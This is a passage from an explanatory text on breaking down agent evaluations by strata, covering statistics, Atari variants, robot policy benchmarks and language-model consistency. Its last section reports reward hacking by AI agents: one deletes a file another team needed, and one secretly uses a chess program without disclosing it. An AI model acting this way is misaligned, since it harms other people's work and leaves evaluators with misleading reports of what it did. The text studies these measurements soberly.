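Agarwal and colleagues also reject having everyone use the same fixed training seeds as a solution. Fixed seeds make results easier to repeat, but they don't show whether an algorithm would work as well with other seeds, and they may favour some algorithms over others.

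### False alarms from testing many strata

The more strata an evaluator tests, the more will look weak by chance. With the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The eight terrain settings form 28 pairs, and splitting each setting into low, medium and high gives nine groups per pair, or 252 in total. Even if the agent performed equally well on all of them, about 13 would look weak at the 5% threshold.

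*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two standard corrections. One, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 252 tests at 5% require a $p$-value below 0.0002. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it can miss failures in small strata. If an agent succeeds on 80% of levels elsewhere and fails all five levels in a group, the probability of five failures by chance is $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, which is above the threshold.

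Controlling the *false discovery rate* is less strict. It accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the strata flagged as weak. The usual procedure sorts the $m$ $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share. It then flags the $k$ strata with the smallest values. This suits a first search, since an evaluator can tolerate a few false leads.

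Gilewicz and colleagues state that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. For each combination of five robots and four sets of levels, they compared the best of 14 methods with the other 13, which makes 260 comparisons. The method with the highest average was probably also lucky, which is the same selection bias that affects the worst levels. A poor method can also avoid being classed as significantly worse if its results are uncertain enough. PAIRED+BiBC averaged 70.3% but counted as "not significantly below" the leader's 91.2% because its runs varied so much, while DR-easy, with an average of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points, counted as significantly below.

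The finding about skin types is also weaker because D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would give $p \leq 0.03$ by luck is about 11%. They describe these results as exploratory.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether, because the tests reduce a result to "significant" or "not significant" and people often take "not significant" to mean that there is no effect. They prefer to report the size of a difference with an interval. An evaluator with 252 groups still needs a rule for choosing which to examine, but can limit that rule to a first search and then measure the gaps on new levels.

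Suppose the search flags 15 groups and the evaluator generates 100 new levels for each, or 1,500 in total. The Bonferroni threshold is now $0.05/15 = 0.0033$ instead of 0.0002. The test would almost certainly catch an agent that succeeds on 80% of levels elsewhere but only 50% in one of these groups. To attribute the failure to the training method rather than to one agent, the evaluator must also show that agents from other training seeds fail on the new levels.

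## Do such breakdowns change the picture for agents beyond small generated games?

Breakdowns change the picture a great deal for agents that play Atari games and robots that follow written instructions. Policies that score high on the standard test often fail almost completely when an evaluator changes one thing. However, the evaluators chose these changes beforehand, so the breakdowns compare known strata, and some of the failures have causes other than shortcuts.

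### Atari games with one rule changed

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console, is the most widely used test of reinforcement learning. Researchers usually train and test an agent on the same game. The games' source code isn't public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates variants by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, some memory cells hold the cars' colours and others control how the cars move.

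The clearest shortcut is in Pong, where each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can tell roughly how high the ball is by looking at its opponent. In the "lazy enemy" variant, the computer's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that watches the ball should still play well.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six types of deep-learning agent on 17 games and 32 variants. All six won ordinary Pong, and five of them lost heavily to the lazy enemy. The exception was IMPALA, a method that trains one agent on many copies of a game at once. Here are some of its scores beside those of PPO, the method behind the first moved-coin experiments:

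| Game | Change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Lazy enemy | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped at the edge | 31 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Breakout | All blocks red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |

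The two Freeway variants differ only in where the cars stop, yet PPO does well on one and IMPALA on the other. An average over the two would make both agents look mediocre.

To compare games that count points differently, Blüml and colleagues calculate the performance change

$$\frac{(M_{\text{changed}}-R_{\text{changed}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}$$

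where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ the score of a player who acts at random. A random player loses Pong by about 20 points, so PPO's fall from 18 to −15 is a change of $(5-38)/38$, or −87%.

Their summary over all games uses the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. By this measure, IMPALA stays above expert human players even on the variants. But it scores nothing on the changed versions of Kangaroo, Bank Heist, Frostbite and Seaquest.

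### Why an easier game is better evidence

If an agent fails on a harder variant, the extra difficulty may explain the failure. Blüml and colleagues therefore focus on simplified variants, where someone who has learned the game should do at least as well as before.

In a test with people, participants practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variant for 15 minutes each. Their average scores were higher on the variant in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant has a different maze. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on ten of the same 15 variants, and the other deep-learning agents generally lost more.

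The comparison favours people in two ways. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variant, while the agents' networks were fixed. The researchers also chose variants that hurt most agents' performance and that they expected not to hurt people's, so the results can't show how often agents fail when a game gets easier. The paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants.

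A variant that is easy for people may still be hard for an agent, so it helps to have a reference agent trained on the variant itself. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents of this kind in their earlier study, with much shorter training:

| Change | Original agent, original game | Original agent, changed game | Agent trained on the changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
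| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, the reference agent won easily, so the variant isn't too hard for PPO. We also know which cue the change removed, and hiding the opponent altogether caused a similar failure in earlier work. Together these results nearly demonstrate the shortcut. Maps of the pixels that mattered to the agent would not have revealed it, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

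The boxing result is weaker evidence because the original agent probably relied on an arm that this variant removes, and people's scores fell on it too.

In Kangaroo, even the reference agent scored zero. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey and also gets points for punching monkeys. Without monkeys, the only points come from reaching the fruit and the joey, which people did easily and PPO never learned to do. The original agent's score of zero therefore shows a missing skill. Blüml and colleagues also count the agents' preference for fighting over rescuing the joey as misalignment, but the game does reward fighting. That is a fault in the reward, unlike in CoinRun, where only the coin gives a reward.

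Colour changes raise a different problem. PPO collapsed in Breakout when the paddle and ball were red, which suggests that the agent no longer recognised them. Such changes hardly affected agents that receive a description of each object instead of the raw image. A network that identifies a ball by its brightness has learned a shortcut in the broad sense, but nothing suggests that it pursues another goal, so this is a capability failure.

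### Robots in slightly different kitchens

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs arm movements. Researchers most often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in object positions too small to notice.

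Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten published policies and varied seven factors one at a time, much as the quadruped benchmark does with terrain. Three policies that score almost the same on ordinary LIBERO came apart:

| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA-OFT, one camera | UniVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 16.8 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
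| Starting position of the arm | 43.7 | 50.3 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 73.2 | 71.8 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 68.2 | 59.1 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.5 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 51.4 | 25.3 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 72.3 | 34.3 | 70.4 |

UniVLA and π0 differ by one point on the original tasks, but UniVLA scores 44 points higher than π0 when the arm starts in a different position and 54 points lower when the image is noisy.

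These gaps are too large to be due to chance. *DIVA* (2026) lists between 1,076 and 1,601 variants for each factor, 10,030 in all, and an evaluation runs each variant once. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of any figure in the table is at most about 1.5 points. This doesn't include variation between training seeds, so a π0 trained with a different seed might have different weaknesses.

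The average for a named stratum can also hide differences within it. "Object layout" covers both adding distracting objects and moving the object the robot has to pick up. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, they found that several policies, including π0 and UniVLA, coped well with distracting objects but badly with a moved target.

A policy may fail from a new camera angle because it has memorised where things appear in the image, or because it can't work out distances from that angle. The drop in success alone doesn't show which. Success also depends on which cameras the robot has. A version of OpenVLA-OFT with a second camera on the robot's wrist succeeded in 59.7% of the runs with a changed viewpoint, while the version without one succeeded in 16.8%. Only the external camera's viewpoint changed, so the wrist camera still gave the usual close-up view.

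### Do the robots read their instructions?

On average, rewording the instruction lowered performance less than any other change except a new background. An evaluator who saw only this breakdown might have concluded that the policies handled language well.

Fei and colleagues suspected otherwise and gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and fell substantially only on the group with long tasks. They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task.

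A reworded instruction does not distinguish a robot that follows the words from one that ignores them, because both succeed, just as a CoinRun level with the coin at the far right does not reveal whether an agent is seeking the coin. Asking for the tomato sauce does separate the two robots. This is also a matched test, like moving only the cheese in a maze, and the recorded behaviour shows that the arm still worked. The evidence for this shortcut is about as direct as in the moved-coin experiment.

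Zhou and colleagues saw the same behaviour in other forms. A policy asked for salad dressing reached for a can of soup that stood in the dressing's place, and it closed its gripper on air when the researchers had removed the bottle. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. The paper's introduction also describes the models as severely sensitive to ordinary rewording, while its results describe them as apparently stable.

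The effect of position is easier to measure. When Zhou and colleagues moved an object more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. For a newer model, π0.5, this happened at about 0.4 units. The arm often went to the object's old location, which suggests a proxy goal and not just clumsiness.

Policies from 2026 do better on many factors, but they still have weak strata, which differ between policies. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% success under changed lighting but 66.0% when the arm starts in a different position. If we weight all seven factors by their number of variants, its average is about 81%. By contrast, *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 96.2% for a changed starting position but only 60.9% for a new camera angle and 58.4% for a new layout.

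The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds just as often when the instruction is reworded, but succeeds in only 9.8% of runs when the camera is moved. A separate planner interprets the instruction first, so the wording never reaches the part that controls the arm. This could explain the stable score even if the robot does not ignore language. Asking it for a different object in the same scene would directly test whether it follows the instruction.

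### Language models that are right most of the time

For language models, much of the recent evidence concerns consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When scored on consistent success across repeats and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

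A drop like this can come from scattered slips. Suppose that a model answers any question in family $f$ correctly with probability $p_f$, and that its attempts are independent. It then gets $m$ answers in a row right with probability $p_f^m$. If $\bar p$ is the average of $p_f$ over all families, the average consistency score must satisfy

$$\bar p^{\,m} \leq \overline{p_f^m} \leq \bar p$$

The lower limit applies when every family is equally hard, and the upper limit when the model always solves some families and never solves the others. With $\bar p = 0.97$, requiring four correct answers in a row gives a score between 0.885 and 0.97, and requiring 16 (four attempts at each of four variants) gives one between 0.61 and 0.97.

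If a model fails one small group of families every time, as we would expect from a firm shortcut on a rare stratum, its score drops very little when the test requires consistency. The score drops most for a model that makes errors at random. Lower consistency therefore doesn't by itself show that a model uses a shortcut. A model can also be highly consistent while using one, as with a CoinRun agent that always runs right on ordinary levels.

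Kelly and colleagues also sort the errors by type and find that 73% of them involve visual perception. Converting this share into an error rate requires knowing how many of the questions were visual. The more useful finding is that extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text questions. This difference between known strata suggests that the models misread the images in ways that more reasoning doesn't correct.

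The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the questions are not a random sample of easy ones. Those models dated from the first half of 2026, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress over the six months before the release.

Repeated runs can separate models that a single run can't. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the confidence intervals for two OpenAI models' first-run scores overlapped on a set of 25 solvable problems. Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them all three times. Sol may be unable to solve nine particular problems, but an 86% chance of success on every problem would also lead it to solve about 16 of the 25 three times in a row.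 Publishing the number of successes on each problem would help distinguish these explanations.

### What an average cheating rate leaves open

*Reward hacking* means satisfying the test that decides the score without doing the task properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents built on language models do this, and its headline figure for each of 20 models is a mean over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using.

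TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a cheating rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A mean of about 4% could come from a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, or from one that cheats every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. The second would be much easier to repair, but much more dangerous to someone whose work resembles that scenario. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it harder for outsiders to look for patterns that the scenario names don't capture.

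The choice of scenarios matters at least as much as the choice of model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time on CheatBench, a separate test by the Center for AI Safety. That is the lowest rate in the article but nearly three times Gray Swan's figure, so neither number shows how often the model cheats in general.

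In these tests, the evaluator can see the shortcut directly, in the deleted file or the copied answer, but it is unclear which features of a task cause it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, ran a matched comparison with GPT-6 Astra in a test of its chess ability. Under the original instructions, the model secretly used a chess program in all 20 runs. Hoang then changed "your ability" to "your own ability" and linked the phrase to a definition that restricted it to the model's own reasoning. The model read the definition and did not use the program in any of five runs.

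Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so the wording mattered. Whether the original runs were cheating is less clear. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, although the model never disclosed in its final answers that it had used one. Nobody disputes that the agent in CoinRun should take the coin, but in a scenario like this one, two evaluators could label the same 20 runs differently and report cheating rates of 0% and 100%.
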